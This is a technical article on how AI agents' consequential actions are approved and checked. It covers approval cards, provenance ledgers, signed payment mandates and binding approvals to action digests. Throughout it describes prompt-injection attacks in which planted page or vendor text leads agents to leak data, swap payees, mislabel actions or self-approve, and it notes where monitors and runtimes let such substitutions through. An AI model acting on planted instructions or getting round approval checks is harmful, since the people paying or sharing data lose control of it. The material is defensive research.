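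When the agent's explanation was present, the trusted card made no difference to the approver that believed the agent. Neither result estimates how people would behave. The comparing approver checked the whole card against the one the user's task should have produced, which no person could do reliably. The believing approver ignored the trusted fields because the researchers programmed it to. Real approvers are presumably somewhere between the two, and may well become more like the believing approver after reading fifty honest explanations in a row.

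Hiding the agent's explanation by default is a reasonable compromise, since the explanation can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task. But removing it made little difference to the language models that Kodathala and colleagues tried as approvers, which gives a builder some reason to leave it out entirely for payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

A card with only the payee and the amount did nearly as well as the full card when the approver compared it with the task. It did worse in another test, where the agent was honest and the simulated approver sometimes overlooked details. In that test, 20% of attacks got past the short card and 6% got past the full one, because the short card omitted things like an email's text or its extra recipients. The researchers chose how often this approver would overlook each kind of detail, so the direction of the result is more informative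 than its size.

### What a second device adds

Kodathala and colleagues expected the phone to matter because they compare agent approvals to the second step of a secure login. They tested this by showing the trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. The results matched those for the phone in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 combinations of attack scenario and simulated approver.

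The three exceptions came from an "allow similar" option, not from the phone itself. Only the phone version in the tests had this option, which lets one approval cover later actions of the same kind. In one scenario, the agent tried to use this permission to reach a new recipient. For a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked a changed recipient, the option cut the attack success rate from 0.20 to zero, because the system refused to extend the permission. For a careless approver, it raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.70, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

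These tests could not have shown a benefit from the phone. The attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's display, so the card on the computer was as trustworthy as the one on the phone. A phone might also make people pay more attention, but tests with simulated approvers would not show that.

A phone used as a second device does not replace a readable card, but Kodathala and colleagues conclude that it is worth adding if an attacker may have taken over the agent's computer, or if an outsider may later need to check the approval. The phone's signature makes that later check possible.

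Using a phone also shifts some of the trust to the gateway. The phone signs a short code that stands for the action, and displays whatever the gateway's web page sends it. A dishonest gateway could therefore show the card for one action and obtain a signature for another. A hardware device that decodes the action itself would prevent this, if it displays the action in terms its owner can understand.

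Banks have long used phones in this way, but customers don't always notice when the details on the phone are wrong. Commonly, the bank texts the customer the amount, the destination account and a code, and the customer types the code into the bank's website to confirm. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports an experiment in which the account number in the text message differed from the one the customer had entered. When half of the digits were different, 21% of users failed to notice, and when only one digit in eight was different, 61% of the attacks succeeded.

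Alzomai and colleagues proposed that the customer use a phone to photograph the payment details on the computer, so that software on the phone can check them against the bank's message. In a trial with 12 people, the phone read the details correctly in 49 of 60 photographs, and cameras have improved since. An approval card can make a similar check without a camera when the user's instruction contains the account number, because trusted code can compare that number with the one in the request and point out any digit that differs.

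## Recording and proving where evidence came from

An approval card can check an account number against the user's instruction only if the instruction includes one, and often it doesn't. If a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice, the agent has to find the account number itself, and the approver can't judge that number without knowing where the agent got it.

Provenance is a record of where a value came from and what it passed through. It can answer three questions:

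- Who supplied the value: the user, the page or someone else?
- What was it made from? An agent may write a file itself and still fill it with data that the user wanted kept private.
- Can an outsider, who trusts neither the agent nor its owner's computer, check the answer?

Simple text matching can help identify who supplied a value. Tracing what a file was made from requires a log of every step, and proving its origin to an outsider requires cryptography.

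### Marking page text and checking the user's words

In the Verifiable Action Card, Irshad and colleagues use code to wrap all page text that goes to the model in a fixed marker, which describes the contents as data from a possibly hostile page and never an instruction. The code also marks the names of buttons and fields, and a rule in the model's standing instructions explains the markers. This takes about 30 lines of code. Nothing forces the model to follow the rule, however, and the researchers don't rely on it because earlier work had found ways around such markers.

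A separate step, the attribution test, compares the form with the user's typed instruction. If code can't find the amount or an outside recipient in the instruction, the card labels the values as coming from the page and shows a higher risk.

In the paper's published algorithm, the attribution test uses only the pending action and the user's instruction, not the markers, although the paper presents the marking as a signal that the approval step enforces. When the card attributes a value to the page, this means only that code did not find the value in the instruction. The value could also have come from the browser's autofill or a saved contact, or the model could have made it up.

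Irshad and colleagues also ran the card with the marking switched off, which made little visible difference in this test. Attack success stayed at 0%, and agents completed 77% of legitimate tasks without the marking and 78% with it. Agents reached the harmful step in 79% of attack trials without the marking and 76% with it, a difference of one or two trials if the trials were split equally among the setups.

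The paper labels this setup "no provenance", which is misleading because the attribution test was still running. That test catches the contact form that sends the user's message to an outside address. The user had asked the agent to submit the form, so without the test the published rules would have rated the action as low risk and the simulated approver would have allowed it. The paper includes no run with the attribution test switched off, so the result is not a reason for builders to leave the test out.

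### Where text matching goes wrong

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to email Sarah, and the form contains an address that begins with "sarah" at a domain the user never mentioned. A test that checks only the part before the @ sign would accept it. Irshad and colleagues therefore require the user's instruction to contain the whole address or its domain. This blocks the impostor's address, but it also flags Sarah's real address unless the user typed it or its domain.

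If the user described a recipient in other words, the test may miss the match and give the approver a needless warning, rather than weaken detection as the paper warns. For example, if the user writes "my landlord" and the form contains the landlord's email address, the paper's algorithm finds no match and raises the risk rating.

In other cases the test is too lenient, because it checks whether the user mentioned a value but not what the user wanted done with it. Suppose the user gives the agent two colleagues' addresses and asks it to send a contract to the first and then tell the second that it's done. If the agent swaps the addresses, they still pass the test because both are in the instruction.

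A builder also has to decide what counts as the instruction. OpenAI advises treating pasted text as third-party material, so the test should search only the words the user typed. Otherwise, an account number in a pasted email would count as the user's own. Trusted code could also search the user's saved contacts and report a match there separately from matches in the instruction or the page. This would remove many of the needless warnings that appear when the user identifies a recipient only as "my landlord" or "Sarah".

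As future work, Irshad and colleagues propose following each value from the page to the action instead of matching text.

### Following data through a task

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a system that follows data in this way, for agents that handle email, documents and purchasing. They call it the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Their main example goes as follows:

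1. A user has an agent reconcile invoices from suppliers and tells it to give the outside auditor only the totals.
2. During the task, the agent reads a note from a vendor that contains planted instructions.
3. It follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
4. It asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The last step looks fine on its own. The user allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The request would also pass an attribution test if the user had typed the auditor's address. It breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local one, such as a forbidden recipient, that an approver could spot in the request itself.

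The ledger relies on a trusted recorder, which logs the operations the agent actually carries out rather than the agent's account of them. Code uses this log to build a graph of files and other resources. Each link shows that one item was derived from another, that the agent copied it somewhere, or that someone gained access to it.

Write *L*(*z*) for the ancestry of an item *z*, meaning everything it came from. When the agent writes a new item *z*′ from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the ledger applies the rule

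*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ *L*(*z*₂) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

A new file inherits the ancestry of every input, even those that may have contributed nothing to the final text, so that a sensitive origin never drops out of the record. In the example, report.csv inherits the ancestry of the invoice rows, whatever the agent names the file.

Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect of that action and everything that led to it. It then returns one of three verdicts:

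- Unknown, if the record is incomplete for this action.
- Violation, if the effect would break the user's policy.
- Allowed, in all other cases.

Under the invoice request, the auditor would receive a file built from raw rows. The user permitted only totals, so the verdict is "violation".

Ancestry alone can't show whether a file is an honest summary or a copy of the raw rows, because both come from those rows. The monitor therefore has to check how the agent derived the file, and the paper gives little detail about how the monitor distinguishes a total from a copy. This is easy when the agent uses a spreadsheet's sum function, but much harder when the agent runs a script it has just written or reads the rows and writes a paragraph about them.

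Under the published definition, a gap in the record produces a verdict of "unknown" even if the visible part already breaks the policy. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a human reviewer with a description of the missing evidence. A builder who does that should also show the reviewer any violation the monitor has already found.

### How well the ledger's monitor worked

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 24 attack templates not used in development, each paired with a harmless version. Two agents, built on the small models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, attempted the tasks. In one setting the software approved everything, and in the other it blocked violations and unknowns.

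Blocking reduced the number of attack runs in which the Llama agent caused an unauthorised effect from 52 of 120 (43.3%) to 6 (5.0%). For the Qwen agent, the number fell from 58 to 7. With blocking, each agent completed only four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

A separate test used 120 scripted decision points that involved a violation and 120 that did not. The monitor detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Among the harmless cases, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It detected 38 of 40 local violations but only 69 of the 80 cumulative ones that the ledger exists to catch.

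The researchers also removed parts of the monitor and tested it under harder conditions. The table gives the results for the Llama agent.

| Setup | Cumulative violations detected (of 80) | False alarms (of 120) | Unsafe effects carried out (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| No lineage links | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| No comparison with the user's policy | 30 | 15 | 27 |
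| Attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Incomplete logs | 51 | 8 | 8 |

Without the user's policy, the monitor found fewer than half as many violations and raised three times as many false alarms. Judging actions by whether they are generally sensitive was a poor substitute for checking them against what this user had forbidden. The Verifiable Action Card likewise depends on the user's words.

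With incomplete logs, the monitor detected far fewer violations, but few unsafe effects got through because the software also blocked unknown cases. This blocking reduced the completion rate for legitimate work to 76.7%. Many real tools don't report everything they do, so this row may be closer to ordinary use than the first.

These figures come from the team that designed the ledger. The scripted cases are five variations on each template, so they are less independent than the same number of unrelated cases would be. The monitor added a median of 24 milliseconds per check and made no calls to a language model. The ledger also turns the same record into a display for approvers, which the researchers tested separately on people.

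### Why lineage is harder in a browser

It is easy to trace where data came from when a program copies a file, but harder when an agent types a value into a web form, because the model may have read twenty pages by then. A strict tracker would have to count all twenty as sources of everything the model types. Soon every value would be labeled as having an untrusted source, and the label would be useless.

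Some agent designs avoid this by keeping sources apart. Irshad and colleagues mention systems that let only a model without tools read untrusted content, and CaMeL, which attaches provenance labels to pieces of data and checks those labels before the agent uses a tool. A label on a single account number is much more informative than one label on everything the model has read.

Websites also leave gaps in the record of where evidence came from. If an agent uploads invoice rows to an online spreadsheet and later downloads a chart, the link between the rows and the chart exists only on the site's server. The recorder has to infer that link or treat the chart's origin as unknown.

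### What the signatures in AP2 cover

A log is enough for someone who trusts the software that recorded it, but a shop or bank has no reason to trust software on the buyer's side. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with digital signatures.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* takes a bleak view of agents. It assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and counts every language model as a potential attacker. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, therefore gives the job of obtaining consent to a "trusted surface", a trusted display run by ordinary code with no language model involved. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

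1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists its contents.
2. The agent prepares two authorisations, called mandates. One is for the merchant and covers what the user is buying. The other is for the companies that handle the payment.
3. The trusted surface shows both to the user. If the user agrees and confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint, it signs them.
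4. The merchant and the payment companies check their mandates, and the merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

| Signed item | Who signs it | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The merchant | The order, including the items and prices |
| Checkout mandate | The trusted surface, for the user | The merchant's signed checkout |
| Payment mandate | The trusted surface, for the user | The payee, amount and payment method, plus a code that identifies the checkout |
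| Receipts | The merchant and its payment processor | Whether they accepted the mandate |

Using two separate mandates also protects privacy. The payment companies don't have to learn what the user bought, but in a dispute an investigator can use the shared code to match the payment to the order.

The user can also approve limits in advance and leave. For example, the user might allow the agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The agent then signs the final mandates with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check the purchase against the limits. The signatures prove that the user approved the limits, but the user may never have seen the purchase.

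The key behind the "user's" signature may not belong to the user. AP2 lets the trusted surface sign with a credential that a body such as a bank has issued to the user, but it also lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key after its app has obtained consent. A merchant who receives the company's signature has proof that the company vouches for the approval, but has to trust the company about whether a person saw anything.

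According to the specification, once all the checks pass, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. They are evidence of what the user saw only if the trusted surface displayed them accurately. In one AP2 example, the agent sends the wallet the mandates and the text for the confirmation screen as separate items in the same request. A wallet built this way should check that the two agree before it asks for a fingerprint.

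AP2 avoids an ambiguity in the Verifiable Action Card, where an amount of 2000 could mean $20 or $2,000. AP2 requires payment amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so 27999 always means $279.99. However, one example in the documentation sets a spending limit of 100.50, and developers who copy it could reintroduce the ambiguity.

### The merchant's name on the sample card

The signed payment mandate gives the payee's identifier and name, and optionally a website. When a user has approved a list of payees in advance, the reference code compares the payee's identifier with those on the list. Kodathala and colleagues confirmed that a merchant could not divert a payment just by using an approved merchant's name.

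However, the sample card shows only the name the merchant chose, so two payees can look alike to the approver. The sample code also doesn't limit the name's length or handle invisible characters.

Signing doesn't fix this. The signature covers both the name and the identifier, so a misleading name stays in the mandate, along with proof that the user approved it. A better card would also show the merchant's web domain, if trusted code had checked that the domain belongs to the merchant.

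The sample may matter less as the standard develops. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced that it would develop standards for agent payments from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a related Mastercard framework. In October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, was working on a way for the parties to a card payment to see what a consumer had authorised an agent to do.

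Online shopping systems are also building on AP2. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains how the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for shopping through agents, carries these mandates. The shopping platform's signature covers both the order and the merchant's signature, so a mismatch will show if either side later substitutes a different order.

### Proving what a website sent

AP2 works only with merchants that have agreed to sign. Most websites sign nothing that a visitor could show to someone else later.

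A recording of a browser's connection to a site does not prove to an outsider what the site sent, even though nearly every site uses TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in the address bar. At the start of a TLS connection, the site uses its certificate to prove its identity to the browser. After that, the site and the browser protect the data with secret keys they share. The browser can be sure who sent the page, but it could also have used the same keys to forge one.

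TLSNotary, an open-source project, and DECO, a protocol that researchers at Cornell published in 2020, solve this by involving a verifier. In outline:

1. The user's software and the verifier set up the connection together, and each holds only part of the secret keys. The website sees an ordinary visitor and does not have to change anything.
2. The user's software commits to the data it received before it has enough of the keys to forge any.
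3. The user reveals selected parts of the data, or proves a fact about it without revealing the data itself. With DECO, for example, someone could prove that their bank balance exceeds a certain sum without disclosing the balance.

In TLSNotary, the verifier can also act as a notary and sign a statement that the user can show to others, who then have to trust that the notary did not collude with the user.

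For an approval request, such a proof could establish that a supplier's site sent the agent a page with a particular account number. It covers only the data sent over the connection. Scripts can rearrange a page after it arrives, so the proof doesn't establish what the agent or the approver saw.

This proof adds almost nothing for a person who approves an action in their own browser, because the browser already identifies the site it is connected to. The proof is useful when the approver works on another machine, as when a finance department reviews payments by a remote agent, or when an auditor asks about the action months later.

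Deployment has been limited. Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchain programs, acquired DECO in 2020. TLSNotary's developers still labelled their releases alpha in 2025. The joint computation also makes a connection slower and more resource-intensive, so a builder would probably use it only for large payments. The Verifiable Action Card, the Cumulative Consent Ledger and Kodathala and colleagues' ASU don't use such proofs.

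### Signed screenshots

C2PA, a standard named after the coalition of technology and media companies that maintains it, lets a camera or program attach a signed record to images and other media. An image's record lists what created the image and any edits since. It also includes a code calculated from the image, so anyone can detect a later change.

If trusted code signed each screenshot when capturing it, the signature would prove that the code produced the image and that nobody had altered it since. Checking the signature would expose one cause of misplaced clicks that Liu and colleagues identified, in which a compromised part of the agent's software changes the screenshot before it reaches the model. Later reviewers would also have an image they could rely on.

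A signed screenshot still doesn't show hidden form fields or where a form sends its data. If the page drew a fake address bar, the screenshot will include it and the signature will still be valid.

The standard has spread mainly through cameras and image generators. In 2023, Leica released the first camera with it built in. OpenAI began attaching the records to generated images in 2024, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed their photographs since 2025. Browser screenshots have had much less attention. Many websites strip the records from uploaded images, so a missing signature is not evidence of tampering.

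Signing devices can fail too. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its camera models after a photographer got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. A builder who signs screenshots has to protect both the signing key and the path images take to reach it.

### When a genuine source is wrong

Suppose an agent is buying a used camera on a large marketplace. The seller writes in the description that the marketplace now takes payment by bank transfer, and gives an account number. The claim is false, but the marketplace's server did send the page. A TLS proof and a signature on a screenshot would both be valid. An approver who saw "verified: sent by the marketplace" next to the account number might trust it more than they would without proof.

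The approver needs to know that the seller wrote those words, but can't learn this from the page's origin. The marketplace could provide this information by labelling its own payment instructions in a form that trusted code can read. Without such labels, a request should describe the number as coming from a page on the marketplace's site, not from the marketplace itself.

A fraudulent shop can also take part in AP2, sign a checkout for a camera it will never send, and pass every signature check. AP2 claims only that the merchant's signature protects the integrity of the offer, meaning that nobody has changed it since the merchant signed. The signature still gives a cheated buyer proof of what the shop promised, but that proof helps only after the buyer has paid, and only if the buyer can find the shop.

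The same problem affects records of what an agent did. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) proposes a standard format for such records, which an outside service can log publicly so that nobody can quietly rewrite them. It is an individual draft that no standards body has adopted. Its most useful idea is that each record of a completed action must state whether the software that controlled the action observed the effect directly or the program that ran the action merely reported success. Readers must treat any other value in that field as no stronger than a report.

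Mih also requires records of refused and blocked actions, because a log of successes can't show that the approval step ever stopped anything. A record may state that a person decided only if one actually did, and the format's only other option is "policy". A model's approval would presumably be recorded as "policy" too, so an auditor could not tell from that entry whether a fixed rule or a language model had allowed the payment. A builder who uses both should record which one made each decision.

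## Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

Some time always passes between an approver's answer and the action it allows. In the clickjacking experiments, a fraction of a second was enough for an attacker. An agent that sends its request to someone's phone may wait for hours, which gives the page, the agent and any saved data much longer to change.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks something, but it changes before the program uses it. With an approval, the check happens when the approver reads the card, and the use happens when the payment or email goes out.

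### What can change after the answer

| What changed | What the approver believed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The payee in a web form | The money would go to the payee the user had named | The page replaced the payee as the browser submitted the form |
| The action's arguments | The agent would carry out the action on the card | The agent came back with different arguments |
| A paused task's saved data | "Approve" would resume the task as it stood | The task resumed with arguments that someone had edited |
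| A link to a file | The path led to the file they had in mind | The link now led to a different file |
| Nothing | One approval allowed one $80 payment | The agent used the approval twice |

Irshad and colleagues built a test page that replaced the payee, and Kodathala and colleagues tested changed arguments, swapped links and repeated payments. All three got through every time when an approval covered only the agent's session, but none did when it covered one exact action. A one-time code, which isn't tied to any action, did not stop the changed arguments or the swapped links.

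Some changes are innocent, such as an airline raising a fare before the approver responds. The approval step only has to detect a change and request approval again, not determine whether the change was malicious.

### Tying the approval to one action

ASU, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, prevents these substitutions as follows:

1. The gateway writes the pending action in one standard form that includes every argument.
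2. It stores this version and computes its digest, a short code that serves as a fingerprint of the text.
3. It draws the approval card from the stored version. If the approver agrees, their phone signs the digest, together with an identifier for this request and a random number that the gateway uses only once.
4. When the agent asks to go ahead, the gateway checks that the approval is still valid and marks it as used.
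5. It executes the stored action. If the agent has sent its arguments again and they don't match, the gateway refuses and nothing runs.

ASU computes its digests with SHA-256, a standard function that turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same digest, but changing even one character gives a very different one. SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same digest.

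The standard form matters because one action can be written in many ways. Two programs may list the same arguments in a different order, or one may write an email address in capitals. ASU puts addresses in lower case, expands file paths and sorts the arguments so that these differences don't affect the digest. Numbers often cause trouble. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which also ties approvals to digests, writes decimals in the style of the Python programming language. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample decimals would give a different digest in a checker written in another language. The mismatch leads to a refusal, which is safe but annoying. Storing money as a whole number of cents avoids this problem.

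Two different actions can also look identical if code joins their values without separators. For example, account 12 with amount 345 and account 123 with amount 45 both become 12345. ASU gives each value a named field, so the boundaries are clear.

The gateway has to check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both pass the check. The single step guarantees that the action runs at most once, but not that it will run. If the connection to a bank fails halfway, the approval has been used and the payment may or may not have happened, so the builder should find out whether it did before asking the user to approve it again.

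An expiry time guards against changes that a digest can't detect. For example, a payment to the plumber may still match its digest after the user's partner has paid the same bill.

### A payment whose amount changes

Suppose a user approves a payment of €80 to a plumber, and the agent then tries to send €800. The gateway compares two records:

| Field | Approved action | Action the agent submits |
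|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay | Pay |
| Payee | The plumber's account | The plumber's account |
| Amount in cents | 8000 | 80000 |
| Currency | EUR | EUR |
| Digest | *h*₁ | *h*₂ |

Write H for the digest function. Then

*h*₁ = H(Pay, plumber's account, 8000, EUR)

*h*₂ = H(Pay, plumber's account, 80000, EUR)

The extra zero makes *h*₂ different from *h*₁, so the gateway refuses the payment. The agent can compute *h*₂ because the function is public, but the approver's phone signed *h*₁, and the agent can't produce a signature for any other digest. If the agent resubmits the €80 payment after it has gone through, the digests match, but the gateway refuses it because the approval is already marked as used.

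A user who expects many similar payments can tick "allow similar" on ASU's card. The gateway then writes the limits itself and includes their digest in what the phone signs. Later actions can change only the amount, up to a cap, and free text, up to a maximum length. Every other approved value, including the payee, must match. The permission also has an expiry and a maximum number of uses.

### The European precedent

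Banks in the EU already have to tie approvals to payments in this way. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls the requirement dynamic linking. When a customer authorises a remote payment, the security check produces an authentication code, and the bank has to ensure that:

- the customer knows the amount and the payee;
- the code is specific to both;
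- the code the bank accepts matches the amount and payee the customer agreed to;
- any change to either makes the code invalid.

The bank may accept each code only once, and it must also protect the information displayed to the customer. According to the preamble, which EU Monitor reproduces, the rule exists because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the regulation doesn't require a digest or any other particular technique, and that the customer's own device doesn't have to compute the code.

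An agent's approval step needs to cover more than the regulation does. An email has no amount, and its text or attachment may matter more than its recipient. The regulation's rule for batches of payments is also rather loose for this purpose, since the code has to match only the total and the list of payees. Read literally, the rule would keep the code valid even if someone moved €500 from one payee's share to another's. If an agent pays a month's invoices with one approval, the digest should include each payment separately.

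The EU is updating its payment law. Radiocor's *Ue* reported that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the new package on 29 October 2026 and that the new regulation would take effect 18 to 21 months after publication. The Council's vote did not make the package law (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), so the 2018 rule still applies.

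### The check in the browser

ASU can execute a stored action because the gateway sends the payment or email itself. A browser agent usually presses a button, and the page's own code then helps assemble the request, so the page can still change the action after the approver has answered.

In Irshad and colleagues' system, trusted code records the recipient and the amount when the user approves the Verifiable Action Card. The code reads both again from the outgoing request as the browser sends the form. If either has changed, it stops the request and shows a new card. It ignores differences in spaces and capital letters in the recipient, and it compares amounts by their digits.

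Comparing digits may be too loose. If the code discards the decimal point, $20.00 and $2,000 both become 2000, and a page could swap one for the other. The paper is also inconsistent about what the check covers. The design lists only the recipient and the amount, while the security analysis adds the verb and the destination. Neither includes uploaded files or message text, so a page could apparently replace an attachment after the user approved it.

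The evidence for the check comes from a single scenario, in which a page showed the payee the user had named but switched to another on submission. The substitution worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 when there was no approval step, and the card blocked it on all three. Irshad and colleagues did not test the card with only this check switched off. They leave systematic tests on changing pages and a more robust way of sending the request to future work. They also acknowledge that the check is limited to what is visible to the code performing the action.

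A builder could go further by holding the complete outgoing request, creating the approval card from it, and sending the request unchanged after the user approves. The approval would cover every field. However, if the user's login expires while the request waits, the agent would have to start again and ask for a new approval.

Even this would miss a change on the website's server. A checkout request that contains only an order number would still match if the shop raised the price after the user approved. AP2's signed payment mandate prevents this when the merchant takes part.

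### How existing agent software performs

Many developers get the approval pause from a runtime, a software package that runs the agent's loop and can stop it to ask a person. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes as of October 2026. They tested nine using a stand-in for the language model, so the test results reflect the runtimes and not a model's behaviour. They read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw, because its loop needs a model.

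They could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. A mechanism passed if the approved action stayed the same even when someone other than the approver could resume the paused task or edit its saved data. It was partial if someone who could edit the saved data could change the action but someone who could only resume the task could not. It failed if someone who could resume the task could change what ran. Changes the approver made on purpose did not count against it.

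| Mechanism and version | Binding | Reason | Single use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Pass | Rejects a resumed task if the arguments differ | Partial |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, code approval | Pass | Runs exactly the code that was approved | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Pass | Keeps the arguments on the server | Not applicable |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partial | Rejects mismatched answers, but not edits to saved data | Partial |
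| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Fail | Runs whatever arguments are in the saved task | Partial |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Fail | Runs whatever arguments are in the saved task | Partial |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Fail | Runs the arguments in a history supplied by the caller | Partial |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, check before a tool call | Fail (low severity) | Later code can change arguments that an earlier check approved | Pass |

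"Partial" in the last column means that an approval normally works only once, but works again if someone restores an earlier saved state. The approvals in these five runtimes have no random number or expiry time of their own.

MCP's pass offers limited reassurance because the user's answer isn't tied to the arguments, even though nobody outside the server can change them. The same software kit showed an identical question for payments of 10 and 10,000.

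The failures are most serious when several people or programs can reach a paused task, as in an online service. A web page normally can't resume a task or edit its saved data by itself. Kodathala and colleagues say a team can close several of the gaps by resuming tasks only from a trusted service. Agno's *Human In The Loop* tells developers to authenticate callers and control who can answer approval requests. These controls block unauthorized callers, but they don't make the runtime check whether a permitted caller has changed the arguments.

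Arun Kumar had earlier reported the Agno problem in versions up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the newest version they tested. Agno had partly fixed a different problem by 3.1.3. In the 3.0 versions, resubmitting an approved call made it run twice, but 3.1.3 ran it once unless someone restored an earlier state. Later releases of any of these runtimes may behave differently. The tests are public, so builders can run them on the version they use.

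None of the runtimes produced an approval record that an outsider could verify, according to the researchers' reading of the code and documentation. They typically store an approval as an unsigned yes or no, so anyone who can edit the data can add an approval. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a record signed with the approver's own key, which would include the action's digest, a period of validity and evidence that the approval had been used. The proposal is an individual draft and has not been adopted as a standard.

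Kodathala and colleagues wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor but did not run them, so the audit does not cover these tools.

### What the formal proofs establish

Testing can show only that particular substitutions fail, not that all of them do, so Kodathala and colleagues also analysed a mathematical model of ASU with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. In the model, a hostile agent chooses every action, sees everything the gateway sends it and every signature from the phone, and can send the gateway any message. The model sets no limit on the number of requests.

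The proofs rely on three assumptions:

- **The approver reads the trusted fields.** They decide from the values the gateway displays, not from the agent's explanation.
- **Enrolment is closed.** Only the owner of the phone can register the first signing key for an account.
- **The page that shows the card is honest.** It shows the action whose digest the phone signs.

Some of the results need fewer assumptions than others:

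| What Tamarin proved | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|
| One approval leads to at most one execution | None of the three |
| If an action runs, the approver's device signed its digest | Closed enrolment |
| If an outsider accepts the record, the approver's device signed exactly that digest | Closed enrolment |
| If an action runs, the approver agreed to that action beforehand | All three |

The difference between the last two rows matters in a dispute. The signature alone proves that a device signed a digest. To conclude that the device's owner agreed to the payment, an investigator also has to believe that the page showed the payment accurately and that the owner read the page.

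Tamarin found an attack whenever the researchers removed an assumption. For example, without closed enrolment, the agent could register its own key for a new account and approve its own actions. ASU prevents this by requiring a one-time token, delivered outside the agent's reach, to register the first key.

The researchers checked 53 statements, including some they expected to be false, and every result was as expected. The proofs cover only the model, and ASU's roughly 5,600 lines of Python could still contain mistakes. The model also leaves out expiry times and assumes that nobody can find two actions with the same digest.

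### When the display was wrong

Suppose the "Save draft" request goes through all five steps, but the text on the card comes from the button's label. The gateway stores the transfer of 5,000 and computes its digest correctly. The approver reads "Save draft" and agrees, and their phone signs the digest. Every later check passes, and the transfer runs exactly once. Binding guarantees only that the stored action is the one that runs, so it doesn't protect an approver whose card described that action falsely.

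Kodathala and colleagues tested a setup in which the agent wrote the approval card but the gateway still bound the approval to the real action. False descriptions succeeded every time against a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked details. When the gateway generated the card from the action itself, the success rate fell to 10%.

Binding can leave the victim worse off, because the signed record is evidence that they approved the payment. Bybit's signers, for example, gave valid signatures for the transaction that emptied the wallet.

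European banks face the same problem when a fraudster poses as the bank and persuades a customer to make a payment. The code matches the amount and the payee, so dynamic linking doesn't detect the fraud. The Portugal Brief reports that the new EU rules would require banks to refund victims of these scams within 15 business days, subject to conditions.

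## Whether people and models notice a misleading request

An accurate approval request helps only if the approver reads it and spots what is wrong. Many tests have used software rules in place of a person, so they can't measure how often someone would overlook an unfamiliar recipient. There are fewer studies of real people, and most are small or concern something other than a web page. They suggest that people miss many problems even when they are shown good evidence. Language models have done better in tests, provided the request contained the right facts.

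### How much better evidence helps people

Hossain and colleagues, whose ledger traces where a file's contents came from, also tested how people use that record. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and had each one approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent. Six were harmful and six were legitimate. Twenty people used each of four interfaces:

- Short prompt: a brief description of the action.
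- Exact action: the description plus the action's real arguments, such as the file and the recipient.
- Full log: all of that, plus the user's original restriction and everything the agent had done, in time order.
- Ledger: the same facts as the full log, but with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated just above the buttons.

In the invoice example, the ledger's statement shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. It doesn't mark this as a violation, so the approver has to compare it with the user's restriction, "summary totals only".

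| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

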